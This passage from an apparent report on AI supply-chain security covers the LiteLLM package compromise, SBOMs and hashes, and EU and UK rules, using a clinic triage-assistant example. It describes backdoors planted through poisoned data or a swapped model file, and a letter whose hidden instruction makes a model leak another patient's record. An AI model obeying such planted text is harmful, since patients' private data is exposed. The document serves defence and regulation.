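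PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The first warning from a user came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and the package normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, since one firm's automated builds can fetch the same package many times a day.

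PyPI estimates from the download count that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. The estimate is rough because it relies on an average rate of installation, but it suggests that almost half of installations lacked a basic precaution, which is to "pin" a package by naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the program with everything it needs) pinned its components, and customers who used it escaped the attack.

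PyPI also recommends lock files that contain the hash of each package, so that installation fails if a package's file has changed under the same version number. But a developer who created a lock file during those two and a half hours could have recorded the hash of a malicious file and kept installing it.

Provenance records could have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, a project's official release process uses short-lived credentials and can attach a signed statement of where a release came from. Users can then notice when a release arrived by another route. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted the scheme, built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and began signing its container images.

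On 21 October 2026 intruders took over LiteLLM's release pipeline. LiteLLM (2026) reports that the pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling a machine remotely. A customer who checked its signature would have confirmed that it came from LiteLLM. As with SolarWinds, the fault lay in the producer's development process, and a check on arrival could not reveal it. Pinning an earlier version would still have helped, because LiteLLM found all earlier versions safe.

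### Watching components after arrival

The vendor's records become useful again when somebody discovers a problem. After the March attack, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, listed the two malicious versions of LiteLLM under the package's standard identifier. A firm with an SBOM for each of its systems could automatically search all the SBOMs for that identifier. LiteLLM may well appear in places where nobody remembers installing it, because other AI tools include it as a component. A hash can serve the same purpose for a model. If a base developer warns that a bad copy is circulating, the vendor can look up that copy's hash to see whether it ever used the file.

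Developers can also wait before installing new versions, which gives others time to find malicious ones. PyPI suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes installation tools ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March and those of telnyx, another package that intruders compromised that month. PyPI blocked telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes. A cooldown can also delay repairs to flaws, so some update tools exempt security fixes. If every user waited, fewer would notice a bad release in its first hours. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM, although it also relies on researchers who routinely scan new packages.

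### Do customers use the inventories?

A common complaint about SBOMs is that suppliers produce them to satisfy a rule and nobody reads them. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who want SBOMs to work. Participants at the July 2025 summit told Hamer and colleagues that different tools still produced different SBOMs for the same software, and that a list of components is only data until somebody combines it with other sources. Some vendors had supplied partial lists, or said they used open-source software without specifying which. Few suppliers issue the companion notices that explain whether a known flaw in a component affects their product, partly because they fear legal liability. Participants worried that AI companies would be just as slow to comply. A clinic has far less bargaining power than a US government agency, so it could expect less from its suppliers.

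One of the same participants also said that an SBOM saves an agency from analysing all of a program's source code again for every new version, because the agency can pick out the components that need to change. Another expected companies to update old components out of embarrassment once customers could see them. Participants also valued an SBOM as a first check for signs of compromise, since it doesn't require access to the software itself. One agency requested the uncompiled code, tested it and produced its own SBOM instead of relying on suppliers' lists, though a customer could hardly do the same for a model's weights.

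CISA replies that the tools have improved considerably since 2021, and that organisations with SBOMs respond much faster to new vulnerabilities than those without. It gives no measurements for the second claim. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concedes that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. The complaint therefore counts against a rule that only requires suppliers to hand over a document, but much less against record-keeping by the vendor, who needs the hashes and version numbers for its own checks whether or not the clinic looks at them.

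### The swapped model file

The vendor can catch fault 2 if, before it starts fine-tuning, it compares the hash of the file it downloaded with the hash the base developer published. The two will differ. It should take the published hash from the developer's own website, because someone who can replace a file on the hub may also be able to edit the hash displayed beside it.

If the developer signs its models, the vendor can check the signature instead, but it has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. An intruder could sign the swapped file with a different key and publish it under a name that looks like the developer's. That signature would be valid but would prove only that the intruder had released the file. If the developer publishes neither hashes nor signatures, the vendor can ask the developer directly or compare copies from several places. Recording the hash of whatever arrived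 would not reveal the swap, because the hash would be that of the swapped file.

The vendor should finish these checks before it opens the file, because some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Other formats, such as safetensors, remove that danger by storing only the weights and a description of them. The swapped weights could still contain a backdoor, which a malicious-code scanner would not find.

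After fine-tuning, the vendor's file has a new hash that matches nothing the base developer published, so the clinic cannot detect the swap from the file it receives. It can ask for the AIBOM and compare the hash in its "Derived from" row with the developer's published value. A mismatch would expose the swap, but a match would be weaker evidence, because a careless vendor might have copied the value from the developer's website without checking its own download. To rule that out, the clinic would need signed provenance for the fine-tuning run, with a hash that the training service computed from the weights it loaded.

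## Requirements on the product: the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

The clinic's vendor could refuse to supply that record, and a small customer has little leverage to insist. In the European Union, two laws impose security duties on sellers whether or not customers ask for them. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most software and connected hardware. The AI Act covers AI systems and the most capable AI models, and cybersecurity is one of many subjects it addresses.

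### How a product law works

A product law sets the properties a product must have before a firm may sell it, and mostly lets the firm choose the technical means. The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and medical devices this way. The manufacturer assesses the product's risks, makes the product meet the requirements, writes technical documentation and shows that the product complies through a procedure called a conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can later ask for the documentation, order repairs or take the product off the market.

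The duties begin when the manufacturer places the product on the market, that is, first supplies it commercially in the EU. That moment is easy to identify for a lift but harder for a program that may change every week. The European Commission addressed this problem in CRA guidance published on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission considers that a manufacturer places a version of a program on the market only once, however many customers download it afterwards. Variants with different components, settings or functions count as separate products.

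An update counts as a new product only if it is a "substantial modification". The manufacturer has to consider whether the update changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance. A vendor that retrains a model on newer letters would have to assess the new weights in this way. Even if the update is not a substantial modification, the vendor must keep its risk assessment and documentation up to date. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026), another law firm, reports that authorities are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

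The manufacturer is the firm that makes the product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. It is responsible for the whole product, including the parts it obtained from others. It has less discretion than a firm following NIST's SSDF, which lets firms weigh cost when choosing practices. Orrick notes that under the guidance a manufacturer may not measure risks against its own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. CRA fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

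### What counts as a product with digital elements

The CRA applies to a "product with digital elements", which is a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions". The latter term covers processing done elsewhere that the product needs to work. Components sold separately also count. The product's intended or foreseeable use must include a data connection to a device or network, as it does for most modern software.

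The CRA is less clear about whether a file of model weights is itself a product. It defines software as computer code, and weights are mostly numbers. Once a vendor builds the weights into a program, however, they are part of something that is clearly a product.

The CRA excludes medical devices, which have their own EU law. The clinic's triage assistant ranks patients by clinical urgency, so it is probably a medical device and therefore outside the CRA. If the vendor also sold an administrative version that only sorted appointment requests and billing questions, that version would probably not be a medical device, and the CRA could apply to it.

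### Hosted AI services

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends on how the vendor delivers the program. Many AI systems run on the vendor's servers, and customers use them through a web page. *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), from the European technology industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, complains that the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) seem to exclude cloud services, while ambiguous wording elsewhere could be read as covering them.

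The Commission's guidance answers most of that complaint. Software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not a product on that basis alone, according to the guidance as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Remote processing comes within the CRA only as part of a product. It must take place at a distance from the product, be designed and developed by the manufacturer or under the manufacturer's responsibility, and be necessary for one of the product's functions.

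For the administrative version, this gives four results:

| How the clinic uses the program | Does the CRA apply? |
|---|---|
| It installs a program that contains the model | Yes, to the whole program |
| It installs a program that sends messages to a model on the vendor's server | Yes, to the program and to the remote processing that it needs |
| It installs a program that sends messages to another company's general model service | Yes, to the program, but not to the other company's service |
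| It opens a website on which the vendor runs everything | No, unless the website supports an installed product |

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) includes remote processing because, according to its recitals, the manufacturer should secure the whole product, wherever the processing happens. But a hidden instruction in a letter works equally well against an installed program and a website, and only the installed program has to meet the CRA's requirements.

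The European Parliament and Council point to another law for cloud services, Directive 2022/2555 (NIS2). It requires organisations to manage risks to their networks and systems, but doesn't list properties that each product must have. It also generally applies only to cloud providers of at least medium size. A small vendor that offers its assistant only through a browser could therefore fall outside both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

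### The properties a product must have

Annex I of the CRA contains the security requirements. Its first part opens with a general rule that manufacturers must design, develop and produce each product so that its security is appropriate to its risks. Thirteen specific requirements follow, and they apply where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they are relevant. In outline, a product must:

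- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, start with secure settings and be able to receive security updates;
- keep out unauthorised users, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, protect commands and programs from tampering, and process no more data than it needs;
- keep its essential functions available, including after an attack, and avoid disrupting other devices and networks;
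- offer attackers few ways in and limit the damage if one succeeds;
- record relevant internal activity and let users permanently delete their data.

A manufacturer that decides a requirement doesn't apply has to justify that decision in the technical documentation. The vendor could hardly dismiss the confidentiality requirement for the administrative version, since patients' letters contain personal information even when they are about a bill.

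### Handling vulnerabilities after the sale

The second part of Annex I sets out eight duties for handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must fix flaws without delay, distribute updates securely and normally free of charge, publish information about the flaws it has fixed, and have a policy for handling reports from outsiders. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time.

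The manufacturer must also identify the product's components and draw up an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the program uses directly. The 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners sets a higher standard because it also covers indirect components. A firm that met only the EU minimum could have missed Log4Shell if the faulty library was an indirect component. Authorities can ask for the SBOM, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it or give it to customers, so the clinic gains no right to see it.

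Regular testing is another of the eight duties. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, manufacturers must review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, rather than only repeating the same ones at intervals. If researchers published a new way to hide instructions in documents, the vendor would have to consider testing for it.

Where technically feasible, manufacturers must supply security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions. This duty suits AI models less well than ordinary software, in which a programmer can often repair one flaw without changing anything else. Retraining a model to remove a backdoor may also change how it handles harmless messages.

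Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products already on the market. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a manufacturer that becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to supply more detail. Its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix. A manufacturer counts as aware when its initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The EU's reporting platform doesn't record that moment, so a manufacturer needs its own evidence that it reported on time.

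### From the product back to its maker and suppliers

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates not only products but also how manufacturers develop and maintain them. Article 1, as reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, introduces requirements for the "design, development and production" of products. Article 13 requires manufacturers to take their risk assessments into account from planning through maintenance.

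But the CRA covers less of the development process than the SSDF does. Orrick reports that the Commission does not count a manufacturer's build pipeline or update-distribution systems as remote data processing. The requirements on remote data processing also don't cover the security of the manufacturer's networks as a whole. Annex I has no equivalent of the SSDF's instruction to separate and protect each development environment.

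For fault 1, the intruder on the build machine, the vendor must therefore produce a secure program but can largely choose how to protect the machine. A risk assessment that ignored such an intruder would be hard to defend after SolarWinds. If the intruder got malicious code into the vendor's updates, the vendor would have to report a severe incident.

Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act also extends the manufacturer's duties to the supply chain. A manufacturer that builds a third party's component into its product, including a free open-source one, must exercise due diligence so that the component does not compromise the product's security. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix the problem in its own product and report it to whoever makes or maintains the component.

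The amount of checking depends on the risk. The recitals suggest looking for a CE mark, checking whether the component receives regular security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities and running further tests. The first three would do little to detect fault 2, the swapped model file. An open-weight model may have no CE mark, and a newly altered copy won't be in a vulnerability database. The vendor would do better to compare hashes or check a signature. The recitals name neither method, but a vendor that skipped such an easy check on the most important component of its product would struggle to show due diligence.

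### High-risk AI systems under Article 15

The AI Act also applies to systems that customers use through a browser. Under the Act, the firm responsible for a system is its "provider", and the strictest product requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or triaging emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs a third-party conformity assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices.

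Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several attacks specific to AI:

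- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components that a developer uses in training;
- inputs that someone has designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting information about the training data.

Model poisoning matters most to a firm that starts from someone else's model, as the clinic's vendor did. The provider of the finished system has to address tampering that may have happened before it received the weights. Article 15 doesn't specify a test for such tampering or how much resistance is enough.

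The list does not include prompt injection. It arguably counts as an input designed to make a model err, but a model that obeys a hidden instruction may be following text as its developer trained it to. The general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs is a firmer basis for requiring protection against it, because the hidden instruction is meant to alter the output.

### General-purpose models under Article 55

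Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" rather than to finished systems. These models are capable enough that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

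A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes that protection in more detail. A developer that signs the code decides which attackers its defences should withstand, including outsiders and its own staff. It then limits access to unreleased weights, keeps track of the copies, encrypts them, checks its training data for signs of tampering and has external reviewers assess its security. These measures apply to the developer's organisation, and a firm that follows NIST's AI profile would recognise many of them. The AI Act therefore combines product-style rules for systems with process rules for the largest models.

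The code offers less to users of open-weight models. Its security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and a developer can stop applying the measures once it releases the weights publicly. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to prevent theft, but they leave the code with no safeguard against someone later replacing the released file on a model hub.

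Signing the code doesn't prove compliance either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, says in its recitals that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### When compliance with one law counts for the other

Some products fall under both laws. A recruitment program that an employer installs on its own computers, for example, is a product with digital elements and a high-risk AI system. Article 12(1) of the CRA spares its manufacturer from proving the same thing twice. The program is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act's Article 15 on three conditions:

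1. The product has the properties that the first part of the CRA's Annex I requires.
2. The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities comply with the second part.
3. The declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The deemed-compliance rule covers only cybersecurity. The manufacturer must still show separately that the program is accurate and robust, and robustness can be hard to tell apart from cybersecurity. If an applicant's odd page layout causes the program to misread a CV, the problem is one of robustness if the effect was accidental and one of cybersecurity if the applicant intended it. The manufacturer could run the same test for both, but deemed compliance would settle only the cybersecurity question.

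The 2026 Omnibus repeated this rule unchanged in a new paragraph of the AI Act, Article 42(3). The European Parliament and Council say they wanted to make the connection between the laws more visible and that the "interplay between the two instruments should not be affected". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, the new paragraph became applicable on 2 August 2026, well before the duties it refers to.

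### Do general requirements cover attacks on AI?

The CRA sets requirements meant to suit any technology, and Annex I mentions neither poisoned training data nor adversarial inputs. Under the deemed-compliance rule, a manufacturer could therefore claim that its recruitment program satisfies Article 15 of the AI Act after testing the program's passwords, encryption and updates but never examining the model.

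The third condition is the main safeguard against this. Article 15 names the attacks, so a declaration that covers only ordinary software security doesn't demonstrate the protection that the article requires. Under a recital to the CRA, the risk assessment of a high-risk AI system should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. As the law is worded, the manufacturer can't skip these attacks. It is less certain that the manufacturer will examine them well, because recitals don't create duties of their own and the harmonised standards that would give assessors something definite to check are still missing.

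Most AI systems are not high-risk, so they rely on the CRA's general requirements alone. These requirements can still address prompt injection. The hidden instruction to copy another patient's record into a reply causes a breach of confidentiality, even though the requirement on unauthorised access may seem satisfied because no one has stolen a password and the assistant has permission to read the records. The manufacturer must also limit the damage that an attack can do. It could meet both the confidentiality and damage-limitation requirements with ordinary code that gives the program access only to the record of the patient whose message it is reading. The model might still obey the instruction, but it would have no other record to copy.

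The CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply here because it is well known that language models can follow instructions hidden in text. A strict reading would bar the sale of any product that lets such a model read strangers' letters, while a loose reading would cover only catalogued flaws and miss this weakness. A more workable approach is to ask whether an attacker could exploit the weakness in the particular product, with its other defences in place. This fits the CRA's emphasis on risk and gives the vendor a reason to restrict what the model can access.

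The general requirements are weakest against fault 3, the backdoor that the base developer's poisoned data left in the model. Nobody knows about the backdoor when the product goes on sale, so the ban on known vulnerabilities doesn't help, and the vendor could miss it even with thorough due diligence. The CRA helps once someone discovers the backdoor, because the vendor must then repair its product and inform the base developer. Article 15 also requires providers to address poisoning in advance, though it cannot give them a reliable way to detect it.

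The legislators seem to regard ordinary product law as insufficient for AI. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council write that the AI Act's requirements address risks "inherent to AI systems", including vulnerability to attack by third parties, and that they complement the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I without duplicating them. The CRA is not listed there, but the same reasoning applies to it at least as well as to laws that are, such as the rules for lifts.

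### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not amend Articles 15 or 55.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act, Article 55, on models with systemic risk |
| 11 September 2026 | CRA duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
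| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Article 15, for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other CRA duties, including Annex I and due diligence |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, Article 15, for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The Annex III date falls nine days before the CRA's main date. A firm that launches a recruitment program between the two dates will have to meet Article 15 but may not be able to use the deemed-compliance rule, because that rule depends on CRA requirements that won't yet apply.

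High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant AI Act date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this depends on when the first unit went on the market, so a provider that sold one copy before that date can keep selling the same design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

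### What the clinic's vendor would owe

The triage assistant's vendor would probably have to comply with the medical device law and the AI Act, but not the CRA. The medical device law has its own security requirements, including protection against unauthorised access. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a third-party assessment, which would make the assistant a high-risk AI system, subject to Article 15 from 2 August 2028. If the clinic also used the assistant to triage emergency patients, it would be safer for the vendor to plan for 2 December 2027, since the Omnibus has no rule on which date applies to a system that is high-risk on both grounds.

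Because the assistant is outside the CRA, the vendor can't use the deemed-compliance rule. It would have to show directly that it had dealt with poisoned data, a manipulated base model and hostile letters. The Omnibus could still change this, because it allows the Commission to limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law in Annex I, section A, such as the one on medical devices, gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned.

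The administrative version would probably not be high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply. If clinics install it, the vendor must already report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. For versions it places on the market from 11 December 2027, the vendor will also have to carry out the risk assessment, give the product the properties in Annex I, produce an SBOM, do due diligence on the base model and provide security updates for several years.

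If the vendor offers the administrative version only through a website, the CRA requires none of this. The vendor would still have to protect patients' personal data under EU data protection law, and comply with NIS2 if it were large enough. A clinic that wanted defences against hidden instructions, or a check on the base model's origin, would have to ask for them in its contract.

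## Duties by role across the life cycle: the UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary code of practice covers the development process, the supply chain and the deployed system in one document, and assigns each task to a role such as developer or operator. A clinic that has to put its security demands into a contract could use the code to work out what to ask for and from whom. ETSI has since turned the code into a European standard.

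### The 2023 guidelines

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with CISA and other agencies, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then based a draft code on the guidelines and published it in May 2024 in a consultation paper, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

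The draft includes two pieces of advice from the guidelines. The first is to consider, when choosing a model, whether a simpler one would be easier to interpret, how sensitive and reliable the training data is, and where the model, data and tools came from. The second is to work out in advance how someone might attack the system, which is called threat modelling. This includes considering ordinary IT attacks as well as those specific to AI, and what would happen to users and wider society if an attacker compromised an AI component. The NCSC and its partners therefore treated the origin of components as a matter for the system's designers as well as the purchasing department.

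DSIT gave two reasons for covering the whole life cycle. First, a risk assessment it had commissioned found vulnerabilities in design, development, deployment and maintenance. Second, much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model, and the system depends heavily on data. The assessment identified 22 examples of attacks on AI, but all except a few were demonstrations rather than real incidents. The assessment is therefore better evidence that weaknesses exist at every stage than that attackers often exploit them.

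DSIT's case for dividing security duties by role rests partly on a survey of 350 UK businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and 39% did not expect AI companies to build any particular security features into their products. Customers like these would not know what security requirements to put in a contract.

### Thirteen principles in five phases

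The final text, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), appeared on 31 January 2025.

| Phase | Principles, in brief |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
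| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The last three phases cover work that NIST's AI profile, which excludes deployment, mostly leaves out. Under principle 13, for example, whoever decommissions a system must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. If the clinic stopped using the triage assistant, its vendor would have to delete any old patient letters left on a server.

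Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of which use either "shall" or "should". DSIT defines "shall" as a requirement of the voluntary code and "should" as a recommendation. In its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT explains that anyone who seeks to adhere to the code should meet at least every "shall" provision. A firm that has never adopted the code can ignore these requirements, but one that skips any of them cannot properly claim to follow the code, and may be in breach of contract if it has promised a customer that it will.

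A provision that uses "shall" can still leave a lot of discretion. Under provision 3.1.3, operators shall apply controls to the risks they find, but they may consider cost and their own risk tolerance. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as the Commission interprets it, a manufacturer may not use cost or its own risk tolerance as its measure of acceptable risk.

### Who has which role

The DSIT code defines five groups:

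- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System operators embed or deploy a model and system in their own infrastructure, or do this for other organisations under contract.
- Data custodians control permissions for the data that a model or system needs, and the integrity of that data. They may also set the policies for its use.
- End-users are employees and UK consumers who use the system.
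- Affected entities are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly.

Most duties fall on the first three groups. The code names end-users and affected entities mainly so that the others will inform and protect them. One organisation may have several roles, as in the clinic example:

| Party | Likely role | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Developer | It created the model |
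| Public hub | None | It offers the model but neither develops nor deploys it |
| The assistant's vendor | Developer, and perhaps system operator | It adapted the model and built the system, and may also install or run it for the clinic |
| Clinic | System operator and data custodian | It deploys the assistant and controls access to patient records |
| Clinic's staff | End-users | They work with the assistant's rankings |

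Patients are harder to assign to a role. A patient whose message the assistant ranks may not be using the assistant in any ordinary sense, but the ranking affects them directly. Read literally, the definitions of end-user and affected entity could both exclude patients like this.

### Checking components and suppliers

Two provisions cover external components and providers. Under 2.4, a developer or operator that uses an external component shall assess its security risks, including those specific to AI, and carry out due diligence. Under 2.7, a developer or operator that works with an external provider shall carry out due diligence on that provider and should make sure it follows the code.

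The assistant's vendor must therefore examine the open-weight model it downloaded, even though it has no contract with the base developer. The clinic must look into the vendor, but making sure the vendor follows the code is only a recommendation. That is probably realistic for a small customer, and it means the code's requirements don't automatically pass from one firm to the next along the supply chain.

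Under Principle 7, developers and operators shall follow secure software supply-chain processes (7.1). An operator may still use a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but shall be able to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists (7.2). It must also assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share its justification with end-users. The clinic's staff would then at least know they were relying on a model of doubtful origin.

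Under 7.3, developers and operators must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The vendor would repeat the tests on the file it received, which might expose the swapped model in fault 2 if that model scored differently from the original. But a backdoored copy that behaves normally on the test questions would pass.

Provision 8.1.2 is a better defence against a swap because it requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. The UK requirement clearly covers weights, while CISA's minimum fields for an SBOM could be read as leaving them out. No provision explicitly requires the recipient to compare the hashes, but 5.2 requires developers and operators to have processes for authenticating their assets. A vendor that never looked at the published hash would find it hard to show that it had such a process.

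DSIT accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned training data only after training, "if at all". Under 8.2, a developer that trains on public data shall record where the data came from, how it was obtained and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned text in a particular month, the developer can check whether it collected any. The draft went further and required developers to validate that public data would not compromise their security. The final code still requires checks on data under 5.4.1, but it no longer implies that a developer can rule out poisoning in advance.

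### Passing on warnings and test results

Under Provision 3.2, a developer that identifies a threat it cannot resolve shall tell the system operator, and the operator shall tell end-users. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and recommended actions to address it.

Provision 3.2 applies to fault 4, the letter with hidden instructions. If the vendor cannot reliably stop the model from obeying such text, it has to tell the clinic, which can then ask staff to check replies before sending them. Provision 2.6 limits the possible damage by requiring developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. This supports restricting the assistant to one patient's record at a time. Provision 3.2 doesn't help with the unknown backdoor in fault 3, because nobody has identified a threat to report.

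Developers shall test every model or system in a security assessment before releasing it (9.1), and operators shall test the system before deploying it, with support from developers (9.2). The operator's test is useful because the clinic's accounts, records and settings did not exist when the vendor ran its own. However, developers are only advised ("should") to share their findings with operators (9.3), and both are only advised to use independent testers (9.2.1). A clinic without its own specialists would probably ask the vendor for help, and so rely on the firm whose work it was supposed to check.

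The role of developer covers two kinds of firm that NIST treats separately, the producer of a model and the producer of a system built on it. Under the UK code, developers pass information about unresolved threats, design documents and test findings to system operators. If the assistant's vendor is only a developer, no provision clearly entitles it to a warning from the base developer. But the vendor may also count as a system operator, because it embeds the model in a system for its customers, and it would then be entitled to a warning. The requirement to release hashes avoids this problem because it covers components made available to "other stakeholders".

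### The exclusion of firms that only sell

The code does not cover what DSIT calls "AI vendors", organisations that offer or sell models and components but play no part in developing or deploying them. The clinic's vendor counts as a developer because it fine-tuned the model and built the assistant. A company that sells a model it trained itself is also a developer. The exclusion mainly concerns resellers, online marketplaces and public model hubs.

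In the draft, these organisations "are not in scope". The final code changes this to "not likely to be in scope", but DSIT made similar changes to the other examples in the table, so it probably wasn't reconsidering the exclusion. A reseller that alters a model, for instance by fine-tuning it for a customer, would become a developer.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the others out. The operator of a hub that only stores model files can't say how the models were trained, and recipients can check the files against the developer's published hash without the hub's help. DSIT also expects businesses that only sell AI to follow its codes on software and on cyber governance. But it describes the AI code as an addendum to the software code, so these sellers are expected to follow only the general rules, without the AI-specific part.

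Some protections also depend on an intermediary such as a model hub. Only the hub can control who replaces a file on its servers, remove a bad copy, or look up who has already downloaded it. PyPI blocked the bad versions in the first LiteLLM attack, but the UK code does not require a model hub to be able to do the same.

Warnings may also fail to reach the customer. Suppose the clinic bought the assistant through a reseller and the developer didn't know who the final customer was. The developer could send its warning under 3.2 to the reseller, but the code would not oblige the reseller to forward it. If the clinic noticed this gap, it could close it with a clause in its contract.

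### The 2024 call for views

DSIT consulted on the draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. It asked whether respondents agreed with its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Of the 116 who answered, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83%, for the supply-chain principle, to 90%.

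These percentages are shares of responses, not firms, and many responses came from trade bodies that spoke for many members. One of them, techUK (2024), reported that some of its members agreed with the plan but most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code.

DSIT did not ask respondents to choose between process, supply chain and product. The closest question was about the four proposed roles, and it drew more opposition. Of 109 respondents, 62% agreed with the roles and 29% did not. The most common request on both sides was for more groups. DSIT added affected entities and extended the definition of developer to those who adapt a model. It also renamed "data controllers" as "data custodians", because the old term has a different meaning in data protection law.

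DSIT also asked for suggestions of missing principles. It turned down requests to cover ethics, bias and safety because the code concerns only security risks to AI. It accepted a proposal to cover the end of a system's life, which became principle 13.

Some opponents of the plan thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. DSIT replied that most respondents supported its approach, so it would concentrate on the global standard. It chose ETSI because industry plays a large part in ETSI's work, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

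Respondents also disagreed about whether the draft was detailed enough. Only 45% of 107 thought it was, and 32% did not. DSIT called the 45% a majority in its response, though it was just the largest group. DSIT commissioned a separate implementation guide from Kainos, a technology company, and kept the code short so that it would not be too prescriptive.

The consultation changed several of the duties that connect one firm to another:

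- The draft required developers and operators to hold AI suppliers to the same security expectations as other software suppliers. The final 7.1 requires only secure supply-chain processes.
- Hashes were one item in a list of things that developers should document. Releasing them is now a "shall".
- The draft recommended adversarial testing and, where possible, an external evaluation. Some respondents objected that no agreed international framework for such testing existed, and the final code leaves the method open.

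Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected financial or other effects, but very few supplied figures. DSIT believes that a successful attack would cost more than good security, but neither it nor the respondents gave figures that would settle this.

### From UK code to European standard

In April 2025, ETSI published its first version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. ETSI kept the code's five phases, its 13 principles and its exemption for academics who build AI systems only for research. The specification has 72 detailed items under the principles (ETSI, 2025). DSIT also planned to submit an implementation guide, and ETSI has a corresponding separate report, TR 104 128.

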